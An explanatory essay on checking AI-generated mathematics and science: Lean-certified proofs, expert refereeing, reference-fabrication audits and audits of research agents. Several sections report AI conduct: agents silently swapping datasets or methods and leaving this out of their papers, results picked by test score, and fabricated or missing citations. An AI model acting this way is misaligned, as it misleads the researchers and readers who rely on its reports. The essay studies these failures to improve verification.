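In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found arrangements that exceed this limit for some fixed ε.

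The model generalised Erdős's own construction, which uses a square grid. Each point of the grid corresponds to a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some whole numbers are the sum of two squares in many ways, which puts many pairs of grid points at the same distance from each other. The model replaced this number system with an infinite sequence of larger ones, in which the number of pairs at the same distance grows fast enough to disprove the conjecture. Much of the needed theory had already been published, but most mathematicians believed the conjecture and had been trying to prove it.

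On the same day, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, published a simplified proof that they had checked themselves. The paper has nine authors, of whom Kallel and El Louadi name five. Bloom writes that the model's original proof was "completely valid". Another author, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, says that he lacks the number theory background to assess the proof in detail, so the nine authors should not be counted as nine independent checkers.

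The readers also improved the result. The model's proof used many prime numbers at once, and Will Sawin, one of the nine, saw that a single prime was enough. The exponent in their published version was only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. A week later, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) cited an improvement by Sawin to about 1.014.

In this case, a language model wrote a correct proof of a major result, and experts confirmed it by reading it. This is evidence that AI-written mathematics doesn't need a formal check, but not that it can do without an external one. It is also only one case, and the result was famous enough to attract unusually capable readers.

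### Ten results with Lean certificates

On 1 August, OpenAI published ten more results, each with a complete Lean proof that used only the three standard axioms of Lean's mathematical library. OpenAI also put the formal statements in separate files, so readers could inspect them without reading the proofs, and included settings for rechecking everything with a second kernel.

Kallel and El Louadi measured how much people still had to read. The proofs came to 20.6 MB and the statements to 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. But the statement files introduced 218 definitions of their own to support 38 theorem statements, instead of using the versions in Lean's shared library, which many people have examined. The result on spherical codes needed 60 of these definitions, while the one on multicolour Ramsey numbers needed three. An auditor has to compare each definition with the standard meaning of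 the term.

Four weeks later, mathematicians were still arguing about one of the ten, a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture. The conjecture concerns groups, which are algebraic structures that describe symmetry. Each group has an associated object called a von Neumann algebra, and according to the conjecture, groups of a certain kind can be recovered from their algebras. A counterexample therefore needs two different groups of this kind with the same algebra. Among other requirements, every element of each group except the identity must have infinitely many conjugates (the elements that correspond to it under the group's own symmetries).

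Within a day, a critique claimed that OpenAI's groups failed this requirement. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, and other commentators pointed out an apparent error in it. The critique seemed to be machine-generated, and its author's institution seemed to exist only as a website. Some participants asked language models which side was right.

According to Kallel and El Louadi, the formal statement includes the disputed requirement and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has confirmed that the formal groups meet it, and the critique could at most reveal a gap in the written argument. Kallel and El Louadi still treat the point as unsettled, which seems to underestimate the kernel's check. The remaining risk is in the statement's other definitions. The statement has 22 definitions of its own, including one for the von Neumann algebra of a group, and an error in any of them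 could produce a true theorem about something other than Connes's conjecture.

OpenAI's records label the whole collection "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi take this to mean that no human expert checked whether the statements were faithful, though they acknowledge that the label doesn't prove it. The Connes statement is only 223 lines long, but anyone auditing it would have to understand von Neumann algebras, read Lean fluently and be willing to spend days on another organisation's claim.

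Their wider argument is that free proof checking moves the work elsewhere. Someone who reads a proof line by line also notices if the statement makes no sense, and that incidental check disappears when a kernel does the reading. If g is the cost of producing a certified claim, a the number of expert hours needed to audit it and H the expert hours available, then

claims produced ≤ budget / g

claims audited ≤ H / a

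OpenAI reported a computing cost of less than $2,000 per problem. In a hypothetical example, a budget of $1 million would pay for 500 claims at $2,000 each. If each audit took 40 hours, ten specialists who each gave 100 hours could check 25 of them.

Kallel and El Louadi assume that nothing will bring *a* close to zero, but their own measurements suggest that it could fall a lot. They recommend using library definitions wherever these exist, and auditing three local definitions is much less work than auditing 60. Their comparison between May and August is also based on two releases by one company. A famous problem may simply attract more willing readers than ten specialised problems.

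### Lean proofs that differ from the written ones

Even a faithful formal statement doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised this expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof.

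The usual procedure for translating a written proof into Lean makes it likely that the two proofs will differ. The model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and nothing compares the result with the written proof. If the written proof is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different one.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the proof that OpenAI announced in September for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI claims that solutions can break down in finite time, and published both a paper and a Lean version. One lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs m + 5. The two versions also differ in the form of a bound on a pressure term and in how they prove it.

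Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The mismatch matters most to a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma or learn the method, because the Lean code may not cover either. Someone who needs only the main theorem can rely on the Lean code, provided that its statement of the theorem is faithful.

The study also offers some evidence that models can help check fidelity. GPT-6 Astra identified the mismatch in the lemma in under four minutes, and the researchers worked through it by hand. But they had named the lemma in their prompt and said they suspected a mistranslation, so the example doesn't show how many mismatches the model would find unaided.

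Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. This would rule out a translator that is right about every possible text, but it gives little indication of how often a good translator would err on the papers mathematicians actually write.

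### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems. If each family corresponds to one problem, about 9% of the problems led to a published result. The August release didn't include the number of problems, so nobody could calculate its success rate.

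A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), which draws on the website Retraction Watch, a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two further manuscripts used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying hypotheses and updating a citation. The withdrawals probably explain why Eigner and colleagues count 719 manuscripts in the release.

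Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that OpenAI found the errors in an internal audit, and that a company representative said about half of the results were published without full verification. Neither news report says whether any of the 17 affected manuscripts had a Lean version. The three withdrawn ones probably did not, because a theorem with a Lean proof of a faithful statement would still have held despite the sign error, and OpenAI could have corrected the text. The 14 revised manuscripts are harder to classify, because a paper can have a sound Lean proof and still need repairs to its written argument.

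At least 2.4% of the manuscripts in the release contain errors. That figure counts only these 17, which the company found within a day, when outside experts had barely started reading. The three withdrawals also show that errors in related manuscripts are not independent. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had been formally verified.

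Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, argued that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. By Eigner and colleagues' count, releasing only those would have left about 42% of the manuscripts, or roughly 300. It would also have removed the kind of error that led to the withdrawals, but readers would still have had to check what the formal statements meant.

### Proofs that experts checked without Lean

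The First Proof project tests how well models write proofs when no kernel checks them. Working mathematicians contribute research problems they have solved, with solutions that have never appeared online. The organisers did not grade the first batch, from February 2026. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) recounts that OpenAI initially thought one of its attempts was likely correct, but reassessed it after criticism from experts and other readers.

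The second batch was more rigorous. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four AI systems themselves on ten problems and obtained 39 solutions, with a technical fault preventing the fortieth. About 30 specialists graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them, with two or three referees per solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions so straightforward that the referee wouldn't need to see them.

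For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing solution. For two others, the best solution needed major revisions, and no system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, in metric geometry. One solution, to a problem about random processes, took a different approach from the human proof and impressed the referees.

These results count a problem as solved if any of the four systems solved it, which is more generous than judging each solution. All the solutions to the three unsolved problems failed, and there were at least 11 of them. The organisers rejected at least three more solutions to the first three problems. At least 14 of the 39 solutions therefore failed, so publishing all of them would have given a reliability of at most 64%. One rejected solution relied on a lemma to which the referees found a counterexample.

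The failures were hard to spot because the systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes remarking that a key claim followed from "standard arguments". Some systems also cited papers that did not contain the result they needed.

Careful instructions did not prevent citation errors. OpenAI's prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro asked for a complete and rigorous proof, with every intermediate statement either proved or carefully cited. The referees still found missing or incorrect citations in at least eight of its ten solutions. On a problem about Möbius bands, three systems passed by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. Two of them did not cite his paper, although one of the two had copied parts of it almost line by line.

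Two of the other systems were harnesses built mainly on the same model. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that such a harness can improve on the model's mathematics, but at substantial cost. The plain model's run cost $117, compared with $3,186 and $4,799 for the harnesses. All three passed the first two problems, which the plain model solved for $25 in total. Only one of the two harnesses passed the third.

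The ten problems were harder for AI than a typical sample, because the organisers had first confirmed that several models couldn't solve them within 30 minutes. Newer models may also do better. The results show that language models can write correct research proofs without a formal check, but someone still has to check which ones are correct. At the same ratio of referees to solutions, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need about 550 specialists.

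A model might take over some of this reading, as DeepSeekMath-V2 did for contest proofs. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes a mathematician's use of AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI reported mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five. One of the five was his own paper, in which the proof was faulty but the theorem still seemed to hold. He points out that checking a specific counterexample can take minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. He doesn't know how many errors the AI missed, so his experience is some evidence of its precision but can't be used to estimate its recall.

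### How far this carries over to empirical science

Empirical research has no equivalent of a proof kernel that can check a whole claim. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, suggest a way to see which parts of a claim a machine can certify. They grade AI-assisted proofs on two separate scales, one for the reasoning and one for any computation the proof relies on. A claim can be trusted only as far as the weakest part it depends on. An exact computation may establish a finite list of facts, but the theorem remains provisional if nobody has checked the reasoning that connects those facts to it.

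Similarly, rerunning the regression in the policy paper from the start of this discussion can confirm that the coefficient is 15. But to conclude that the policy caused the change, a reader must also accept the assumption of parallel trends, which no program can prove. Lean can check the reasoning in mathematics as well as the computation, whereas the reasoning in economics depends on facts about the world that the dataset may not contain.

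The problem of fidelity carries over almost unchanged. The script that drops rural counties has the same fault as the altered twin prime statement. Kallel and El Louadi say that their argument applies exactly to software and cryptography, where a machine can prove that a program meets its specification but not that the specification describes what users need. For financial models and compliance rules, they expect people to do most of the checking, because machines can do less of it.

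Generating many candidates is also riskier in empirical work than in mathematics. OpenAI could give its model 4,000 problems, and the kernel would reject a faulty derivation however many attempts the model made. An agent that runs thousands of regressions will find many that pass a significance test by chance. A similar risk arises in mathematics when the model writes the formal statement as well as the proof, because a wrong statement may be much easier to prove than the right one. Fixing the statement before the search for a proof begins prevents the model from switching to an easier one. The closest equivalent in empirical work is a plan that researchers register before they see the results.

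## Audits of AI-assisted research in use

Audits examine work that people or agents have already finished, whereas benchmarks and controlled experiments use tasks researchers have chosen and often errors they have planted. The largest audits have checked references, because software can look up whether a cited paper exists. Audits of research agents are much smaller, but they cover errors that can't be found by checking a catalogue.

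### Two audits of 2.5 million papers

In May 2026, two teams published audits that each covered about 2.5 million papers. Their methods differ, and so do their totals.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited biomedical articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of journal papers. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), their software looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record it found with the details in the citing paper. It filtered out likely false alarms, then searched four databases for the remaining mismatches. The researchers classed a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of the databases, and as an ordinary error if it was a real paper with the wrong identifier.

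Among 97.1 million references, researchers found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. Most affected papers had only one or two, but in the most extreme case the researchers described, 18 of 30 references did not exist.

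Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in four collections: arXiv, bioRxiv, the social-science archive SSRN and a 10% sample of recent PubMed Central papers. They don't decide whether any particular reference is fake. Instead, they estimate

hallucinated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models spread

The subtraction is meant to remove typing errors and obscure sources, which have always produced some mismatches. The matching works as follows:

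1. Software extracts each title and searches for it in an index of academic papers. This matches 95.1% of references.
2. A language model removes entries that are not academic references, such as news articles, which leaves 2.33% unmatched.
3. The software extracts the remaining titles more carefully and searches again, which leaves 1.54%.
4. It looks up the rest in Google Scholar. Whatever it still can't find counts as unmatched.

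By August 2025, the estimated share of hallucinated references was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. The projected total for 2025 is 146,932 hallucinated references.

For PubMed Central, this rate is about 20 times the one in the Topaz audit. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* gives the Topaz team's rate for the last quarter of 2025 as 51.3 per 10,000 papers, which works out to roughly 0.013% of the references the team checked.

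Part of the gap probably comes from what the Topaz team left out. According to Practical Neurology, they excluded references without a PubMed identifier and estimated their method's precision but not its recall. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares the two audits, puts the total number of references at 125.6 million, so the team did not check about 23% of them. Invented papers are less likely than real ones to have an identifier, so many of the fabrications may be among the unchecked references.

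Zhao and colleagues' method could instead overcount, because their subtraction also includes mismatches with any other new cause, such as more citations to work too recent for the indexes. They report that their estimates held up in sensitivity tests. The true figure may well lie between the two teams' estimates, but both teams found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024.

Neither audit can prove that a language model wrote a given reference. Topaz and colleagues also mention paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, as a possible source. Zhao and colleagues found more hallucinated references in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). This supports the view that language models produced the references but doesn't rule out other explanations.

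Zhao and colleagues also note that hallucinated references kept increasing while developers released reasoning models and search tools. This is inconclusive evidence against scale because the audit lacks the number of references that authors took from a model, which is needed to calculate a fabrication rate. In experiments from 2023 to 2025 that Zhao and colleagues cite, models fabricated between 20% and 91% of the references they produced. At the 20% rate, arXiv's 0.39% would mean that authors took about 2% of their references from a model without checking them. If that share doubled while newer models fabricated a third less often, the number of fake references would still rise. Publication also takes time, so a 2025 paper may contain output from a 2024 model.

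### References that passed peer review

NeurIPS is a leading AI conference, and at least three reviewers read each submission. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers the conference accepted in 2025. They list 100 hallucinated citations from 53 papers. Two of the citations name "Firstname Lastname" as the lead author. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* notes that GPTZero was also promoting its new citation checker. But the company published the full list, so anyone can check the citations.

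Other conferences have the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one non-existent reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of them came from the most recent conference.

NeurIPS reviewers are separate verifiers by almost any standard. They did not write the papers, they know the field, and they help decide which papers are accepted. They still missed these errors, probably because few of them looked up the references. Even an independent verifier with authority can fail to do the check that would reveal an error.

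Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 citations by their main defect. Sixty-six were entirely invented, 27 mixed real and false details, and four had a working link or identifier that led to a different, real paper. Ansari argues that familiar names and working links make reviewers less suspicious. This is plausible, but Ansari did not study any reviewers.

Some of the 100 references have less serious errors than the word "fabricated" suggests. One cites a real paper, MuSR, but names the wrong conference, omits two authors and adds someone who did not write it. Zhao and colleagues check only whether the title exists, so they would count this reference as real.

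Ansari also traces one invented citation in a NeurIPS paper to an earlier preprint and suggests that a model learned it from the preprint during training. However, the two papers share a subject and the unusual name "NFL-BA", so the preprint looks like an earlier version of the NeurIPS paper. If it is, the authors may have reused their own reference list.

The NeurIPS list doesn't show how many fake references the reviewers caught, so it can't be used to calculate their recall. Zhao and colleagues come closer to measuring recall, using 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. They estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references got past moderation. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to journals, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

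Moderation therefore stopped about 21% of the fake references, and the journals' editing and review removed about 15%. Both figures need some caution, because arXiv's moderators don't set out to check references and the journal figure leaves out preprints that journals rejected and nobody published elsewhere. The highest-impact journals had markedly fewer hallucinated references and the lowest-impact journals had more, with no consistent pattern in between.

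### Why a lookup catches them cheaply

Looking up a reference requires no understanding of the paper that cites it, but it takes time. The arXiv papers in Zhao and colleagues' audit had about 30 references each. At two minutes per reference, a person would need about an hour per paper, or about 21,600 hours for the 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025. Software can do most of this work, and if it compares each reference's title with the record behind the link, it can also detect links that work but lead to a different publication.

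Models are unreliable when asked to judge from memory whether a paper has been retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers and asked which had been retracted. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with many retractions. Another 50 were papers of his that had not been retracted, and the remaining 32 were by other people named J. Boldt.

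On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers, compared with about 4.5% of the other authors' papers, so they seem to have relied partly on his reputation. Publishers announce retractions publicly, so a chatbot that always looked them up would do much better.

Automated lookups produce many false alarms, however. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, started with 464 suspicious references, and the researchers confirmed only 30 as hallucinated when they checked by hand. They were deliberately conservative, so some of the others may be fake too. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 1.54% of references were unmatched before the last lookup, several times the share they estimate to be hallucinated in three of their four collections. Lookups are best used to reduce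 millions of references to a list short enough for people to check.

The catalogues used to check references may become less reliable as fake references generated by AI enter them. Google Scholar creates entries for works that other papers cite, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries for papers that don't exist. Their procedure accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so it would accept a fake reference that enough papers had cited.

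A lookup also misses citations of real papers for claims that aren't in them. Zhao and colleagues believe these citations are more common than invented titles and much harder to detect.

Finding a fake reference after publication has so far had little effect. University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers Topaz and colleagues flagged. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*, adds that none of the few retractions and corrections dealt with the fake references. The affected papers include 28 reports of clinical trials and 79 systematic reviews, which doctors use to write treatment guidelines.

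The authors couldn't influence the evidence the auditors used, but the auditors had no power over publication. Topaz and colleagues recommend running the same check when authors submit a paper, before peer review. An editor could then hold the paper until the authors had corrected the reference, or reject it.

### Errors that the finished paper hides

A reader can spot a fake reference without access to the experiments, but other errors leave almost no trace in the finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) designed tests for four such errors and applied them to two research agents, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2.

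The tests used a task invented for them so that the agents' models could not have seen it in training. The agents had to write programs that classify sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. Each test isolated one kind of misconduct.

**Choosing easy datasets.** The researchers offered 20 datasets of varying difficulty and asked the agents to pick four. They disguised the names and shuffled the order, but showed the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group 47% of the time, compared with 18% when the researchers hid those scores. Agent Laboratory instead took the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were, in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice.

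To test whether the agents trained on the test data, the researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of its labels. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the agent had used the test labels. Neither agent did this.

A few scores in the test were above the limit because the agent had replaced the dataset with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself. One Agent Laboratory run scored 71% on a subset of the data when the limit was 70%, and its paper did not mention the subset. In five runs of AI Scientist v2, the agent also reduced or replaced the data, and its papers sometimes left this out.

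To test whether the agents would report only the more flattering result, Luo and colleagues gave them two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the data so that the two gave conflicting results. They found no sign that the agents deliberately chose the more flattering measure, although the agents sometimes substituted measures of their own.

**Selecting results after seeing the test scores.** Both agents generate several versions of a study and use an automatic score to decide which to write up. Luo and colleagues took five versions with a clear ranking and reversed the order of only their test results, so that the version with the best training results had the worst test result. The agents' scores then favored the versions with better test results.

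A test score tends to overstate a method's accuracy when the same score is used to choose which method to report. Suppose an agent tries 20 methods, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on a test set of 1,000 items. If their errors are independent, the best one will typically score about 72.7% by luck. If the paper reports only that method, readers will see no sign that it was selected from 20.

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to detect these problems. Its verdicts were right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

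Suppose 60% of papers are sound and the auditor is equally accurate on sound and flawed ones. By the reliability formula, releasing only the papers the auditor accepts would raise reliability to 61% if it reads the paper alone, and to 81% if it also has the logs and code. A separate reviewer with full power to reject papers would add almost nothing if it read only the paper, because sound and flawed papers look alike.

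In NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, Shah says that the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. The paper itself mainly describes undisclosed changes to the data, a serious but narrower problem. Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, took the findings seriously and replied that such systems already carry warnings that people must oversee every stage. Users can follow that advice only if they have a usable record of each stage.

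Luo and colleagues had no human comparison group, so their study does not show whether agents choose convenient datasets and report their best results more often than people do. The agents used models from 2025 or earlier. Agents using newer models might report their choices more fully, but the bias would remain if the harness still selected studies by their test scores.

### Which records exist

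Most developers don't release the records that an auditor would need. At least 11 of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues classified came with code but no random seeds or execution traces. Readers can learn from the code what a system can do, but they need a trace to see what it did in a particular study, including how many results it discarded.

Nine of the systems could feed their results into another round of research without a person. In seven of these, the loop only reran experiments mechanically, and in one the developers claimed a stronger check that no outside party had confirmed. The only system with external validation inside its loop was built before language-model agents existed. The two people who classified the systems agreed less often about autonomy, novelty checks and the selection of results than about what developers had released, so the figures for code and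 traces are the most dependable. The figures describe a small selection of published systems, not all the agents that researchers use.

Even when an agent's record is complete, someone who understands the subject has to read it. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) catalogue 28 incidents from four agents that their group uses in the Earth sciences. In one, an agent lost access to a high-resolution version of a climate model and substituted another version. It recorded the change correctly in its log, but the set of simulations no longer represented what the researchers intended, and anyone who hadn't read the log would have missed the change.

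In another incident, the agent subtracted historical data from a climate projection and interpreted the difference as climate change. The historical data came from a reanalysis, which combines observations with a model, so the difference also included the climate model's bias. The files were correct and the program ran without errors. A reviewer caught the mistake because they knew that the usual method is to subtract the climate model's own simulation of the past.

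Kuznetsov and colleagues also describe an experiment by another group that suggests how to prevent some of these errors. An agent analysing river basins produced a figure within a few per cent of the right values, but it had silently left out a correction for how much of each grid cell is land. When the researchers restricted the same models to a set of validated tools, the share of tasks solved on the first attempt rose from about 5% to 82%, though the experiment had only seven tasks. The 28 incidents can't give an error rate because nobody reports how many sessions had no incident.

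### Four attempts at a complete paper

Case reports describe errors that people caught before publication. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports four attempts to take a machine learning idea from a proposal to a finished paper. Six agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the work, and Claude models wrote the code and the text. Three attempts failed while the experiments were being run or evaluated.

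One failed attempt was meant to combine two published methods for planning ahead. Training hit a time limit after 1% of the planned steps. The agent then replaced the central method with a simpler, standard one, which it described as far more efficient, instead of dealing with the limit. The code would have run, but it would have tested a different idea. The researchers saw this kind of drift repeatedly when a task became difficult.

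Instructions were not enough to prevent such problems. When told to search for the latest version of a software library, the agent skipped the search and installed an old one. The researchers then supplied documentation and more specific instructions, but after an error the agent often attributed the error to the library and went back to the familiar version. This is direct evidence against relying on prompts, although it comes from one set of models and the researchers did not compare other prompts.

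The fourth attempt produced a paper on detecting prompts that get around a model's safety training. Agents4Science, an experimental conference for papers with AI systems as first authors, accepted it along with 47 of the other 253 valid submissions. One AI reviewer found no significant weaknesses, but two other AI reviewers and a human expert gave it lower scores and criticised its limited scope. The paper passed the conference's code audit.

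The system had human help. People stopped most of the failed experiments, even though the system had an agent for deciding what to do after a failure. They also edited the accepted paper in two rounds, partly to tone down overly optimistic claims. The case report therefore supports human checking, but it can't show how reliable the paper would have been without it. One success in four is also a poor estimate of the system's success rate, because the researchers had already selected these four ideas with advice from people who wrote the papers that inspired them.

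### Can people check it all?

The strongest objection to relying on human checks is that too few people are available to do them and those people aren't careful enough. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, calculates that the gap between what agents produce and what people can verify could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. This assumes that agents' abilities double every four to seven months while human capacity stays the same.

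That doubling time refers to the length of the tasks that agents can complete with a 50% success rate. It doesn't measure how many research claims they make, and longer tasks don't necessarily produce more claims. The calculation also assumes that better tools won't help people check claims faster.

More direct evidence shows that the reviewing load is growing. Submissions to NeurIPS more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, from 9,467 to 21,575. In a preliminary investigation of the 2026 position papers, NeurIPS found that 273 of 969 submissions received the maximum score from a detector of AI-written text. This score indicates substantial use of AI throughout a paper, but it doesn't mean that AI wrote all of it. It also doesn't measure whether the paper's claims are right.

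People are also unreliable checkers, at least by default. The arXiv and journal figures imply that existing screening removes at most about a fifth of fake references. Each fake reference had also got past an author who knew where it came from and could have looked it up. This is the audits' clearest sign of over-trust, because some of these authors were AI researchers who presumably knew that models invent references.

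Hallucinated references were more common in papers by small teams and by authors with few earlier publications. On arXiv, last authors on affected papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. Larger and more experienced teams may catch more errors, but they may also use AI less. Careless referencing also predates chatbots, and CIDRAP cites reviews that found errors in about a quarter of the references in medical journals.

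These figures describe people who mostly weren't looking for fake references. They don't measure how many faulty arguments an expert would find when asked to look, or how long that would take. Experts in the First Proof project rejected many plausible AI-written proofs, but reviewing 39 solutions took about 30 specialists.

Mo proposes dividing the work into three levels. Software checks everything for consistency, format and basic statistics. People inspect a random sample and anything the software flags. High-stakes claims get a full review. Mo would also stop an agent for human review at fixed points, such as before it moves from exploring ideas to testing a hypothesis, or when its results deviate from the expected pattern.

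How well sampling works depends on how the errors are distributed. If a paper has 44 references and one is fake, an editor who checks ten at random has a 23% chance of finding it. In the paper with 18 fakes among 30 references, checking three at random would reveal at least one 95% of the time. In the Topaz audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two known fakes. Sampling references within each paper would miss most of these papers, so software should check every reference.

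Sampling whole papers is instead a way to estimate how reliable a large batch is. If experts read 100 randomly chosen papers and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the batch contain one. This assumes they notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limit rises to about 6%. Reading 100 papers is feasible even if an agent has produced 10,000, but the estimate does not identify the flawed papers among the other 9,900.

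The sample also has to come from a complete list. If an agent deletes its failed attempts, experts who read only the finished papers can't know how many tries each result took. Mo therefore wants harnesses to automatically record every prompt, output and decision, along with the exact model version. The version matters because Mo also suggests lighter checks for agents that have done well in a field, and a company can change the model behind an agent without telling its users.
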